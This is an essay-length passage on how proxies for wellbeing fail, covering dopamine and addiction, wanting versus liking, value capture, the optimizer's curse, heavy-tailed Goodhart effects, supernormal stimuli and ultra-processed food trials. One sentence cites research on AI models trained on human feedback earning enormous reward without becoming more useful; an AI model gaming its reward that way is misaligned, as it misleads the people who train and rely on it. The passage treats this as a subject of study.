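Suppose a girl climbs a wall and unexpectedly finds blackberries on the other side. Her brain releases a burst of dopamine, which strengthens connections that were active at the time, including those involved in climbing the wall. After several good afternoons, the strength of these connections roughly reflects what climbing the wall has been worth on average. When she next has an hour to spare, she is more likely to think of climbing the wall than of a plan with weaker connections.

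A brain needs a proxy for wellbeing because it can't observe wellbeing directly or foresee all of an action's consequences. To choose between things as different as food and company, it also has to rank them on a single scale.

The proxy stops matching the goal when something raises dopamine without doing the good that usually goes with it. Many addictive drugs do this, and computational models of addiction describe the effect more exactly. The neural connections behind drug use grow stronger, so the brain overvalues the drug and everything associated with it. The brain also adapts to the drug, so the user needs larger doses for the same effect. Other activities lose value by comparison, and the user may neglect friends, meals and sleep. John and colleagues see a similar process in excessive unhealthy eating and other harmful habits.

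Several things keep the proxy aligned with the goal. Most people restrain harmful impulses every day, and laws and customs help them. In a commentary published with the article, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues add that the brain pursues many goals at once. Separate circuits in the hypothalamus drive feeding, drinking and mating, and another region, the striatum, settles conflicts between them. Each goal is a poor proxy for fitness if pursued to the limit, but together they are a better one. On this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on one goal.

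The account explains why a brain that learns from reward is open to addiction. It explains less about why only some people become addicted, though it mentions that researchers have linked the risk to factors in childhood and adolescence. John and colleagues also suggest that if addiction is a natural risk of pursuing goals through neural signals, calling it a brain disease may encourage too much medical treatment and too little social and economic reform. That doesn't quite follow, because a natural risk of how the body works can still be a disease, as heart disease is.

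### Whether the brain has a goal at all

Tuomas Pernu, another of the commentators, thinks this talk of goals is misleading. A failure is a mismatch between what happened and what someone desired, so he asks whose desires count. For the dopamine system, addiction is a success, because the system is working as it should. Some addicts are willing, and their addiction might even be a success for the whole person. Pernu would rather describe two adaptive systems that adjust to each other. Which one controls the other then depends on the wider perspective an observer adopts.

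He is right that the brain's wiring does not settle which perspective to take, but the perspectives are not equally relevant to every question. For example, a gambler deciding whether to hand his bank card to his sister has no reason to judge the choice from the perspective of his dopamine system.

Sacco (2024) raises a different objection in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*. Economists have often assumed that people try to maximize utility, which they traditionally understood as pleasure. Sacco argues that organisms instead engage in what biologists call allostasis. They predict what the body will need and adjust in advance, as when a runner's heart speeds up before a race. This involves trade-offs among many requirements that no single quantity sums up. People also want meaning, independence and connection with others, which a theory of pleasure-seeking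 describes badly.

Sacco adds that dopamine does not measure pleasure. It signals a prediction error:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If a rat expects nothing and gets sugar worth 10 units, the error is 10. Once the rat has learned to expect the sugar, the error is 0, though the sugar may taste just as good. If the sugar then fails to arrive, the error is −10. This signal is useful for learning, but someone who tried to maximize it would be pursuing rewards that are better than expected.

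All this is more damaging to the economists than to John and colleagues, who also deny that dopamine is a pleasure chemical. Their main disagreement with Sacco is that they think consistent choice requires a single scale, while he holds that the brain balances many criteria. Both could be partly right, because a brain might weigh many needs and still have to rank its options when it acts. Sacco also writes that the organism's implicit goal is survival and health, so he has replaced one account of a person's good with another that needs just as much defending.

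### Wanting and liking

Felt reward covers both wanting, the pull towards a reward, and liking, the pleasure it gives. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated the two in experiments that began in the 1980s, when many researchers believed that dopamine produced pleasure.

Rats can't describe their feelings, so the researchers measured liking by their facial reactions. Rats lick their lips after tasting sugar and gape after tasting something bitter, and human babies react in much the same way. The researchers dripped solutions into a rat's mouth through a small tube, so that the rat tasted them whether or not it would have chosen to, and counted its reactions on slowed-down film.

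In the central experiments, researchers used a toxin to destroy rats' dopamine neurons, removing up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the regions that matter most for reward. These rats stopped eating and would have starved beside a full dish without tube feeding. Yet they licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitter quinine as normal rats do. When the researchers paired a pleasant taste with nausea, the rats learned to react to the taste with disgust. The rats had lost nearly all their wanting, but they still felt pleasure and kept at least some of their ability to learn about it.

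Berridge and other colleagues later ran the opposite test, using mice with a mutation that raised dopamine between nerve cells by about 70 per cent. The mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less and were harder to distract. But when they tasted sugar, they did not lick their lips any more than ordinary mice did.

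Cindy Wyvell and Berridge showed that reminders can trigger wanting. They taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and, in separate sessions, taught them that a certain cue meant free sugar. They then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in motivation. During the test the lever produced no pellets, so the taste of sugar could not encourage the rats to press. The drug made them press much more while the cue was present, but it did not increase their liking for sugar in the facial test.

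Wanting can even attach to something an animal has only ever disliked. Berridge and Mike Robinson taught rats that a particular lever signaled a squirt of painfully salty water, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that induced a severe salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it before tasting the salt again. Pleasure could not have guided them, because they had no memory of enjoying salt. But their bodies now lacked salt, so the result fits Sacco's claim that motivation tracks bodily needs better than it tracks pleasure.

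These results are strong evidence that dopamine does not create pleasure, but they leave open whether it mainly drives learning or mainly motivates animals to seek rewards. The weaker step in the argument is inferring a rat's feelings from its facial expressions, since lip-licking is itself only a proxy for pleasure.

Evidence from people is less clear but supports the same conclusion. Some Parkinson's patients start to gamble, shop or binge compulsively after taking drugs that imitate dopamine. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed about 3,000 patients and reported in 2010 that 17 per cent of those on such drugs had a compulsive disorder of this kind, compared with 7 per cent of those who were not. Other differences between the two groups could explain the gap, though doctors have often seen the compulsion fade when a patient reduces the dose.

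Berridge and Robinson built a theory of addiction on the distinction between wanting and liking. They argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more reactive to reminders of the drug, and that this change can last for years after the final dose. The drug need not become more pleasant, and often becomes less so. This seems to conflict with the loss of dopamine sensitivity that John and colleagues describe, but both may occur in the same person, whose brain could respond weakly to rewards in general and strongly to the sight of a syringe.

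If wanting can rise while liking stays level, choice is no longer good evidence of enjoyment. When a woman orders coffee every morning at a café that also sells tea, we reasonably infer that she enjoys coffee more. A gambler's hundredth visit to the casino shows that he strongly wants to go, but he may have enjoyed the last fifty visits less than he would have enjoyed an evening at home. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking by definition reflects the addict's preferences. One can keep that definition, but then we can't infer from an addict's preferences that he enjoys what he chooses.

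The proxy also has two links, from wanting to pleasure and from pleasure to a person's good, and either can fail. A person can want something they won't enjoy, as the gambler may, or enjoy something that harms them, such as a drug that feels wonderful and ruins the liver. Outside the laboratory, wanting and liking mostly go together, and nobody knows how often they diverge as far as they did in these rats.

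### When a person adopts the metric as a value

A person can also lose track of a goal while thinking about it quite carefully. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one way this happens value capture. Someone with rich values that are hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason with the simpler version instead.

One of Nguyen's examples is the step counter. Suppose a woman buys one to get fitter and spend more time outdoors. A year later she is pacing the kitchen at eleven at night to reach 10,000 steps, and she has given up swimming because the device doesn't count it. Besides rewarding her for walking, the step counter has changed what she regards as a good day.

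Value capture requires more than responding to an incentive. An academic who chases citations to keep her job, but privately thinks her least-cited paper is her best, still judges by her own standard. Her values have been captured when she concludes from the citations that the paper can't be very good.

Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable to this because numbers are clear, easy to compare and easy to defend to others. His main worry, beyond inaccuracy, is that institutions design metrics to suit thousands of people, so a person who adopts one gives up the work of fitting her values to her own life. George Ainslie makes a similar point in his commentary on John and colleagues. He writes that a proxy that makes a good story can become a goal in its own right, and can then persist without predicting anything, as long as it is easy to grasp and stands out from its rivals.

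Value capture differs from the failures in earlier examples because it may leave the person with no standard for noticing that something has gone wrong. A ministry that ties school funding to exam results still wants pupils to learn, so it can notice when the exams no longer serve that goal. Someone who has come to want steps for their own sake may believe things are going well simply because her step count is up.

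Adopting an outside measure can also be good for a person. A man with diabetes who comes to care about his blood sugar readings for their own sake may live longer as a result. People also learn most of their values, including the good ones, from others. Nguyen himself admires games, in which players adopt an artificial goal for an hour and then drop it. We can say that the woman with the step counter is worse off and the man with diabetes is better off only if we have a view of what is good for each of them.

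### What a person's own good could be

In their commentary, Wendy Higgins and colleagues describe the problem with measuring wellbeing before defining it. Wellbeing may mean happiness, satisfaction with life, flourishing, getting what one prefers or quality of life. Some researchers have judged one wellbeing scale better than another because its scores correlate more strongly with income, governance and freedom. Higgins and colleagues object that nobody can say why this makes the scale more valid without a definition of wellbeing. The same objection applies to John and colleagues' account, which works for any definition of the goal and so can't be used to identify which behaviours are failures.

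Pleasure is the simplest candidate for a person's own good. By this standard, gambling no longer serves a gambler who has stopped enjoying it, and people are well placed to judge their own pleasure. But if pleasure is the target, it can't also be a proxy for the target. Motives then fail only when people want things they don't enjoy or give up greater pleasures for smaller ones, and a drug that gave lifelong bliss without side effects would be a complete success. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could supply any experience a person wished for, and expected most people to refuse to plug in. Some of that reluctance may come from attachment to the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, nearly half chose to stay.

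Health is a useful standard for a person's good because a doctor can check it. It explains what is wrong with a pleasant drug that destroys the liver, and it is close to Sacco's implicit goal. But the history of animal welfare science shows the danger of relying on it. Heather Browning and Walter Veit recount in another commentary that early researchers in that field, to win scientific respect, defined welfare as how well an animal was coping and measured it by heart rate and stress hormones. For a long time they overlooked whether animals had any good experiences. People also give up health for things they value more, as a mountaineer does, or a parent who goes without sleep for a sick child. It would be odd to call all of these people victims of a failed proxy.

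The remaining candidate is reflective endorsement, or what a person would approve of when calm and well informed. It allows people to differ, so the mountaineer can be right to climb and her brother right to stay at home. It also distinguishes an addict who hates his craving from one who accepts it. John and colleagues come close to this view when they require only that nobody automatically equate what a person chooses with what that person ought to prefer by their own standards.

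Ainslie offers a way to apply the idea without appointing an outside judge. He would call a reward signal a hijacker only if it produces a temporary preference, and would reserve the word "goal" for what outlasts such preferences. His explanation relies partly on how people discount the future. In many experiments the value of a delayed reward falls along a curve like this:

present value = A / (1 + kD)

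A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a night at the casino is worth 50 to a gambler, and a family trip five days later, which he can afford only if he stays away, is worth 100. Let k be 1 per day. Ten days before the casino night, he values it at 50/11, or about 4.5, and the trip at 100/16, or about 6.3, so he plans to stay at home. Four days before, he values both at 10, and after that he prefers the casino. On the night itself, he values the casino at 50 and the trip at 100/6, or about 17, so he goes.

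This fits the gambler well, but it has the odd consequence, which Ainslie accepts, that an unwavering preference for a drug would count as an ordinary goal. Only its eventual harm to evolutionary fitness would distinguish it from any other. Value capture raises the same problem, because the woman with the step counter might endorse her 10,000 steps whenever she was asked. Defenders can reply that she isn't well informed, or that she would change her mind if she remembered what swimming was like. They may be right, but they then have to say how much information and calm are enough. Anyone who wants an AI system to follow people's corrected preferences faces the same difficulty.

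The candidates agree about some cases and divide sharply over others.

| Case | Pleasure | Health | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple who use contraception and want no children | No failure | No failure | No failure |
| A gambler who no longer enjoys gambling and wants to stop | Failure | Failure if stress or poverty makes him ill | Failure |
| A heavy drinker who enjoys it, knows the risks and accepts them | Failure only if illness costs more pleasure than drinking gives | Failure | No failure |
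| A mountaineer who is often cold and afraid but values the climb | Possibly a failure | Failure if she is badly hurt | No failure |

Reflective endorsement gives the most plausible results overall, mainly because the mountaineer's choice passes the test. It is also the hardest to measure and the easiest to misuse, since anyone who dislikes a person's choice can say that the person hasn't reflected enough. Browning and Veit recommend that welfare scientists use a few measures of different aspects of welfare, without becoming too attached to any one of them. This works for the gambler because he is miserable, he wants to stop, and his health may well be suffering too. The measures conflict for the drinker, so a claim that his motives have failed him is partly a claim about how he ought to live.

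## Regressional failures: choosing what seems best

Because of regressional error, the most attractive option is, on average, worth less than it seems, even if attraction is an unbiased guide to worth. "Unbiased" here means that the attraction people feel towards all options of a given true worth averages out at that worth.

Suppose a woman new to a city judges its restaurants from the street. The true quality of the food, G, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Her impression, M, is G plus an independent error with the same distribution. One restaurant makes an impression of 3. As with the exam scores, half of that is on average due to true quality, so the expected quality is 1.5.

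She should still eat there. A restaurant with an impression of 1 has an expected quality of only 0.5. Her choice has about an 84 per cent chance of being better than that one, and only about a 2 per cent chance of being worse than the average restaurant. It will probably fall short of her hopes, but she will still have done well compared with her alternatives. Regressional error can't by itself make a motive harmful, because following the stronger attraction still beats choosing at random.

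That conclusion assumes that the options cost the same and that she judges them all equally well. If she pays a price that only a meal worth 3 would justify, she'd have done better to cook at home. Suppose she also knows a café where she has eaten fifty times, so her impression of 1.4 contains almost no error. A new restaurant with an impression of 2.4 has an expected quality of 1.2, so the café is the better choice even though her impression of it is lower. When some impressions are less reliable than others, the unfamiliar options are the most likely to rank first by luck.

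### The optimizer's curse

The disappointment grows with the number of options. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied it in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. If the projects are all equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen project's estimate exceeds its true value on average by 0.56 standard deviations with two projects, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

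The proof takes one line. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares the option someone chooses with the one that is truly best:

(chosen estimate − chosen value) ≥ (chosen estimate − best value) ≥ (best option's estimate − best value)

The left-hand step holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the right-hand step holds because no estimate is higher than the chosen one. The last quantity averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the average disappointment on the left can't be negative.

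Disappointment is greatest when the projects are equally good, because their estimates then differ only by luck. Real differences between projects reduce it, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They reported an error in their simulation in a published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper.

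Errors that affect every option equally matter less. If hunger makes every dish on a menu look better by the same amount, a diner may order too much but will still choose the right dish.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, as in the restaurant calculation. Ben-Haim asks where those prior expectations are supposed to come from. One answer is to look at how much a whole group of similar options varies. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar article by the post's author, published a year later, both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can do this. Someone who has tried forty restaurants has enough experience to do it informally, but someone choosing a career usually doesn't.

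### How well taste predicts nutrients

Sweetness is a standard example of a pleasure that signals something useful. In a Dutch study of how well it does so, 19 young adults tasted fifty common foods, spat them out and rated their sweetness against sugar solutions of known strength. Among foods that contained sugar, sugar content accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in sweetness. The figure was 71 per cent for raw and moderately processed foods and 42 per cent for highly processed ones. If we treat sweetness as sugar plus noise, the share of variation explained by sugar corresponds to the one-half in the restaurant example.

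Only 15 of the 50 foods were raw or moderately processed, so the comparison rests on few cases. The calculation also excludes sugar-free foods, including diet cola, the clearest example of sweetness without sugar. This probably makes the signal look more reliable than it is in a supermarket.

Larger studies have found a similar link. For *Similar taste-nutrient relationships in commonly consumed Dutch and Malaysian foods* (2018), Teo, van Langeveld and colleagues trained a tasting panel in each country and profiled 469 Dutch and 423 Malaysian foods. Sugar accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in sweetness in the Dutch foods and 38 per cent in the Malaysian ones. About two-thirds of the Malaysian foods were cooked, compared with 29 per cent of the Dutch foods, and other flavours in a cooked dish may mask its sugar.

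*Taste of Modern Diets* (Teo, Tso and colleagues, 2021) compared 263 foods in Singapore by degree of processing. The correlation between sweetness and sugar was 0.72 in unprocessed foods and 0.42 in ultra-processed ones, which are industrial products with ingredients that home cooks don't use. Squaring these figures gives 52 and 18 per cent. In unprocessed food, sweetness is therefore almost exactly as reliable as the woman's impressions of restaurants, but it is much less reliable in ultra-processed food.

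In the same study, however, the links between fatty taste and fat, and between saltiness and sodium, were stronger in ultra-processed foods. All these correlations may be somewhat too high because of how the researchers filled in missing taste ratings. They borrowed each one from a similar food, chosen partly for its nutrient content.

Sweetness seems to be a worse guide to energy. Teo, Tso and colleagues report that earlier studies found no link between sweetness and calories in American, Australian or Malaysian foods, although foods that tasted fattier did tend to have more calories. Nobody can run the same test on the foods of 50,000 years ago, and today's unprocessed foods are an imperfect substitute because farmers have bred many of them to be sweeter.

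Regressional error doesn't explain why people eat too much sugar. It would mean that people who chose the sweetest food got less sugar than the taste had led them to expect, though still more than from a blander food, since even a correlation of 0.42 is positive. The usual complaint is that sweet food contains plenty of sugar and that the sugar does harm. That may be an extremal failure, and feeding trials are better evidence for it than correlations. The weak signal in ultra-processed foods is partly due to manufacturers, who decide what goes into them.

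### Forecasts of future pleasure

People also choose by imagining how much they will enjoy something. Here the proxy is the pleasure they expect and the target is the pleasure they get, whether or not that pleasure is good for them.

For a 1998 paper, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors to predict how happy they would be in the years after winning or being refused tenure. The professors expected a large difference, but former assistant professors who had been refused tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had received it. In later experiments, college football fans overestimated how long a win would keep them happy. Their forecasts were more moderate if they first wrote down what else they would be doing in the days after the game.

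Gilbert and Wilson call this overestimate the impact bias. Selection can't fully explain it, despite its resemblance to the optimizer's curse. The fans hadn't chosen the result because it looked best, and people also overestimate how bad they will feel after losses. Independent errors that averaged zero would cancel out across a large group, so an average forecast that is too high suggests that the fans share an error, such as forgetting that they will have essays to write on Monday.

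Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the bias comes from how the questions are worded. Many experiments ask people how they will feel *about* an event and later ask how they feel in general. A fan may be delighted about the win whenever he thinks of it, as he predicted, and still report an ordinary mood while doing his laundry. When the later question mentioned the event, Levine and colleagues found that forecasts of intensity were fairly accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies that word both questions alike. The criticism seems to hold up well for intensity, but people could still be mistaken about how an event will affect their daily lives. Someone who takes a job because it will make him happy presumably hopes to feel better day to day, not only when he thinks about the job.

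For regressional error, the average matters less than whether forecasts put things in the right order. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed published data in 2012 and found a correlation of roughly 0.3 between forecast and actual feelings. This correlation compares people, so it shows that those who expected to be happier than others tended to be. But a man choosing between a beach and a city needs to know whether his own forecasts rank the two correctly, and an experiment that asks each person about a single event can't measure that.

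### Errors that selection may have favoured

Random error differs from a bias that is there for a reason. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains many unnecessary fears by comparing them to a smoke detector. People put up with an alarm that goes off when they burn the toast because an alarm that missed a fire would be far worse. If running away always prevents the harm, an animal should run whenever

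probability of danger > cost of running / cost of being caught

Suppose running uses 100 calories and being caught by a lion is as bad as losing 100,000 calories. The animal should then run from any noise with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a lion. For noises just above that threshold, it will run unnecessarily about 999 times in 1,000. A high number of false alarms therefore doesn't show that fear has failed. Nesse adds that this is why doctors can often suppress pain or a cough safely, since the body can usually manage without that particular response, though occasionally the response is vital.

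The same reasoning could apply to attraction. If climbing a tree for nothing did little harm and missing a beehive did a lot, selection would have favoured people who were too optimistic about finding one. In 2013, Carey Morewedge and Eva Buechel reported some evidence that such exaggeration is useful. Their participants made more extreme forecasts about their feelings when they could still influence an outcome than when it was already settled but unknown to them. This suggests that high hopes help motivate people to act, although it doesn't show that selection favoured the exaggeration for that reason.

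A bias of this kind can serve genetic fitness at the person's expense. A panic attack reduces fitness only through lost energy, time and chances to reproduce, but the person also has to live through it. Unlike random error, bias can also make a whole class of options look better than it is, however many of them someone tries. If it exaggerates every option equally, it doesn't change their order, only how often people act.

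### When the error has a heavier tail than the target

Everything so far has assumed that enormous errors are rare. When errors are normally distributed, stricter selection weakens the correlation between proxy and target among the top options, but the expected value of the target keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* therefore calls this case benign.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, explain why a heavier-tailed error can turn that correlation negative. In one of their cases, the target g is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, in which the probability of an error near x falls in proportion to 1/x^β. Under such a law, the larger we know an error to be, the further beyond that point we should expect it to go. Among options whose proxy exceeds a high cutoff m,

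average proxy for options with target g = m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

With β = 4 and a cutoff of 11, the worst options that pass the cutoff have a target of 0 and an average proxy of 16.5. The best have a target of 1 and an average proxy of 16. Every option needs a huge error to pass, but the worst options need a slightly larger one, and the larger the required error, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. Among the options that pass, a higher proxy therefore goes with a lower target.

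The expected target first rises as selection tightens, then drops sharply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit for this kind of case. If the overall correlation between proxy and target is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive, and even with a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14 per cent. When the target also follows a power law, selection can be much tighter before it becomes counterproductive. In one of their examples, the limit is roughly the best option in four million.

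Even in this severe form, the expected target falls only to its average across all options, as long as the error is independent of the target. The most selective chooser then does only as well as someone who picks at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a similar result for AI models trained on human feedback, where heavy-tailed errors allow a model to earn enormous reward while being no more useful than before that training. The chooser can do worse than chance only if the errors depend on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors and the expected target falls without limit.

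It is hard to find a human motive known to meet the condition. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a simulation in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers underestimate this drift and test 100,000 versions of the algorithm. Their measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, yet the version that scores highest on it gives the user a satisfaction of 986, when the best version would have given 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this is not compelling evidence. The result also depends heavily on the formula for satisfaction, which gives up to 100,000 points for a perfect match in a single round and only about 100 for a miss of 0.1. And the faulty proxy belongs to the designers, so we can learn little from the example about the user's own feelings.

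Felt attraction probably can't have an unlimited upper tail, because neurons can fire only so fast. But the error can still be heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if a few options are disastrous, the gap between proxy and target is enormous for those options even when the proxy is ordinary. An investment that feels like a 2 and loses a man his house might be worth −1,000 to him, which makes the error 1,002. For attraction to become a harmful guide, such disasters would also have to be common enough among the most attractive options to outweigh the good ones. Testing this would require data on how attractive people found a wide range of options and how each turned out, and no one appears to have collected it. Addictive drugs are the obvious candidates for such disasters, since they can be both the most attractive thing in a person's life and the most destructive. But a drug produces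 its attraction by acting directly on the brain's reward system, so the attraction isn't an unlucky error of judgement.

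## Extremal failures: stimuli beyond the ancestral range

A preference that guides an animal well in every situation its ancestors met can still mislead it in one they never met. Suppose that larger eggs hatch into stronger chicks in one species of bird. A bird that always favours the larger of two eggs will do well as long as birds laid both. If an experimenter puts a plaster egg the size of a melon beside the nest, the same preference can lead the bird to neglect its own clutch.

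Natural selection doesn't prevent this, because it works only on situations that occur:

pressure on a response = how often ancestors met the stimulus × how much the response helped or harmed them

A bird that sits on a plaster egg can lose a whole brood, but natural selection could not act against this mistake while nobody made plaster eggs. The bird's response to such an egg therefore depends on how its nervous system happens to extend a rule that worked for real ones. Preferring larger eggs takes less neural machinery than preferring larger eggs only up to 6 centimetres, and no ancestor gained anything from having the limit.

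Learning can also push an animal's preference past the best example it has met. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a yellowish-green light and gave some of them nothing for pecking at a slightly yellower one. When he then showed them a range of colours, the pigeons trained on both lights pecked most at a greener light, which had never earned them anything. Selection could similarly make birds prefer eggs larger than their own if most of the objects they mistakenly sat on were pebbles smaller than eggs.

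People's preferences tend to have an upper limit for things their ancestors could get too much of. People like salt in soup up to a point and then find it disgusting, and many of their ancestors lived within reach of sea water. A limit for fat is harder to find. *The battle over “food addiction”*, a 2025 review, reports that people of normal weight kept preferring fattier food with no upper limit, and that added sugar strengthened the preference. But an experiment can only show this up to the fattiest food it serves, and the fact that few people drink oil suggests that there is a limit.

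### Eggs, beaks and beer bottles

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who coined the term "supernormal stimulus", offered oystercatchers a choice of three eggs to sit on: one the size of their own, one the size of a herring gull's larger egg, and one twice as long as the gull's. The birds mostly chose the giant egg, though they could hardly get on top of it.

Some of Tinbergen's dummies triggered a response without looking much like the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Tinbergen and his colleagues showed chicks various models and counted the pecks. A red knitting needle with three white bands drew more pecks than an accurate model of a gull's head.

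The clearest case of a preference with no upper limit comes from a butterfly, the silver-washed fritillary. Males find females partly by the flicker of their orange wings. In the 1950s Dietrich Magnus showed males an orange pattern on a rotating drum. The faster it flickered, the more it attracted them, far beyond the rate of any female's wingbeat and up to the fastest flicker their eyes could detect.

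In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described the best-known example from the wild. In Western Australia, they saw males of a large brown beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and had rows of small glass bumps that reflected light much as the female's dimpled wing cases do. They then put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males on bottles in all, and none left until someone pulled it off.

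Nobody designed the bottles to attract beetles, just as nobody designed street lamps to attract moths. If the male beetles passed over real females for the larger, shinier bottles, they were doing some optimizing themselves, but we can't tell from four bottles on open ground whether they did.

These cases are good evidence that the strongest trigger for a response can be something that never existed in nature. They are weaker evidence about people. Tinbergen studied responses that a simple feature triggers in much the same way in every member of a species, whereas what people eat depends heavily on learning, custom and price. The experimenters were also looking for dummies that worked, so we can't infer from their successes how often exaggeration has this effect. The failures also differ in kind, because a chick that pecks at a knitting needle gets no food, while someone who prefers crisps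 to boiled potatoes still gets fed.

### Feeding trials of ultra-processed food

Several popular writers have suggested that ultra-processed food is a supernormal stimulus. A good way to test whether it makes people overeat is to supply all their food and weigh what they leave.

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) studied ten men and ten women who lived in a research hospital for 28 days. Each person ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. Staff served about twice as much as each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. As served, the two diets' meals contained similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

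People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount in two weeks on the unprocessed one. Less than half of each change was fat, and some of the rest was probably water, since people also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet. The extra energy came from fat and carbohydrate but not from sugar, which people ate at about 93 grams a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the unprocessed one.

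A longer British trial found a smaller effect (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*). Researchers delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight or obese adults, who spent eight weeks on each diet, with four weeks in between. Both diets followed official British advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. They reported eating 327 fewer kilocalories a day on the minimally processed diet.

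Participants lost weight on a diet that was about 90 per cent ultra-processed, but they had already been getting two-thirds of their energy from such food before the trial, and the trial's versions were healthier than their usual ones. If ultra-processed food is supernormal as a class, choosing healthier products can evidently outweigh the effect.

Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, doubt that either trial reveals a lasting effect. They point out that intake on the ultra-processed diet in the hospital trial fell by about 25 kilocalories each day, and calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within another two weeks. Their calculation assumes that intake on the unprocessed diet stayed constant. That intake also fell slightly, though not by a statistically reliable amount, and allowing for this,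 the gap would take about three weeks to close. Both estimates extend a straight line well past the data, and the gap was still 459 kilocalories a day in the second week.

Their criticisms of the British trial are harder to dismiss. Ten people withdrew during the minimally processed diet and none during the ultra-processed one, so those who stayed may have been unusually keen on plain cooking. The minimally processed diet also had an advantage only in the first of the two periods, perhaps because participants followed it less closely when it came second.

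A third trial, in Japan, found an even larger gap of 814 kilocalories a day, but it had only nine participants, who spent a week on each diet. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects that none of these studies isolates processing, because the diets also differed in other ways. Hall and colleagues, for example, served ravioli in one diet and baked cod in the other. This is a serious problem for anyone who blames processing itself, but the question of supernormal stimuli depends more on which of the differences made people eat more.

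### Whether heightened reward explains the overeating

If ultra-processed food worked like Tinbergen's giant egg, we would expect people to find it more appealing than ordinary food. In the hospital trial, participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant and felt equally hungry and full on both. In the British trial, participants rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower, so some of the difference in that trial may be because they found that food a bit dull.

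Other explanations don't require the food to be more pleasurable. One is energy density, the number of calories per gram. Hall and colleagues matched the energy density of their meals only by counting drinks, to which they had added fibre. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85 per cent more calories per gram. If fullness depends more on the volume of food than on its calories, people would consume more calories from these meals before feeling full.

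Eating speed may matter too. People in the hospital trial ate the ultra-processed meals about 17 kilocalories a minute faster, so they may have eaten more before they began to feel full. Eating speed depends largely on texture, because people chew soft food less before swallowing it.

*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of texture directly. Forty-one adults ate soft food for two weeks and food that took more chewing for another two. Both diets got about 95 per cent of their energy from ultra-processed products, had the same energy density and were liked equally. People ate 369 kilocalories a day less on the chewier diet. They also lost a little fat on it, though their weight didn't differ between the diets. The softer diet was fattier, but correcting for that still left a gap of about 310 kilocalories.

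*Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a 2026 review, describes another experiment, in which 50 people ate more when meals were soft than when they were hard, whether or not the food was ultra-processed. In *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial published in 2026, people who ate less because the food was slow to chew didn't make up for it later.

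The effect of energy density is harder to separate from those of other features of ultra-processed food. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) matched an ultra-processed diet for energy density with one that was not ultra-processed, gave people aged 18 to 25 two weeks of each, and then offered them a buffet. Overall, they ate about as much after either diet, but participants aged 21 or under ate more after the ultra-processed one. This tests how a diet affects later appetite, not how much of that diet people eat when they can serve themselves.

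A second trial at Hall's hospital should be more informative. It enrolled 66 people and finished in August 2025, according to BiotechHunter's registry entry, *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*. It compares an unprocessed diet with three ultra-processed ones: one that is energy-dense and rich in "hyperpalatable" foods, one that is only energy-dense, and one that is neither. If heightened reward matters, people should eat more on the energy-dense, hyperpalatable diet than on the one that is only energy-dense.

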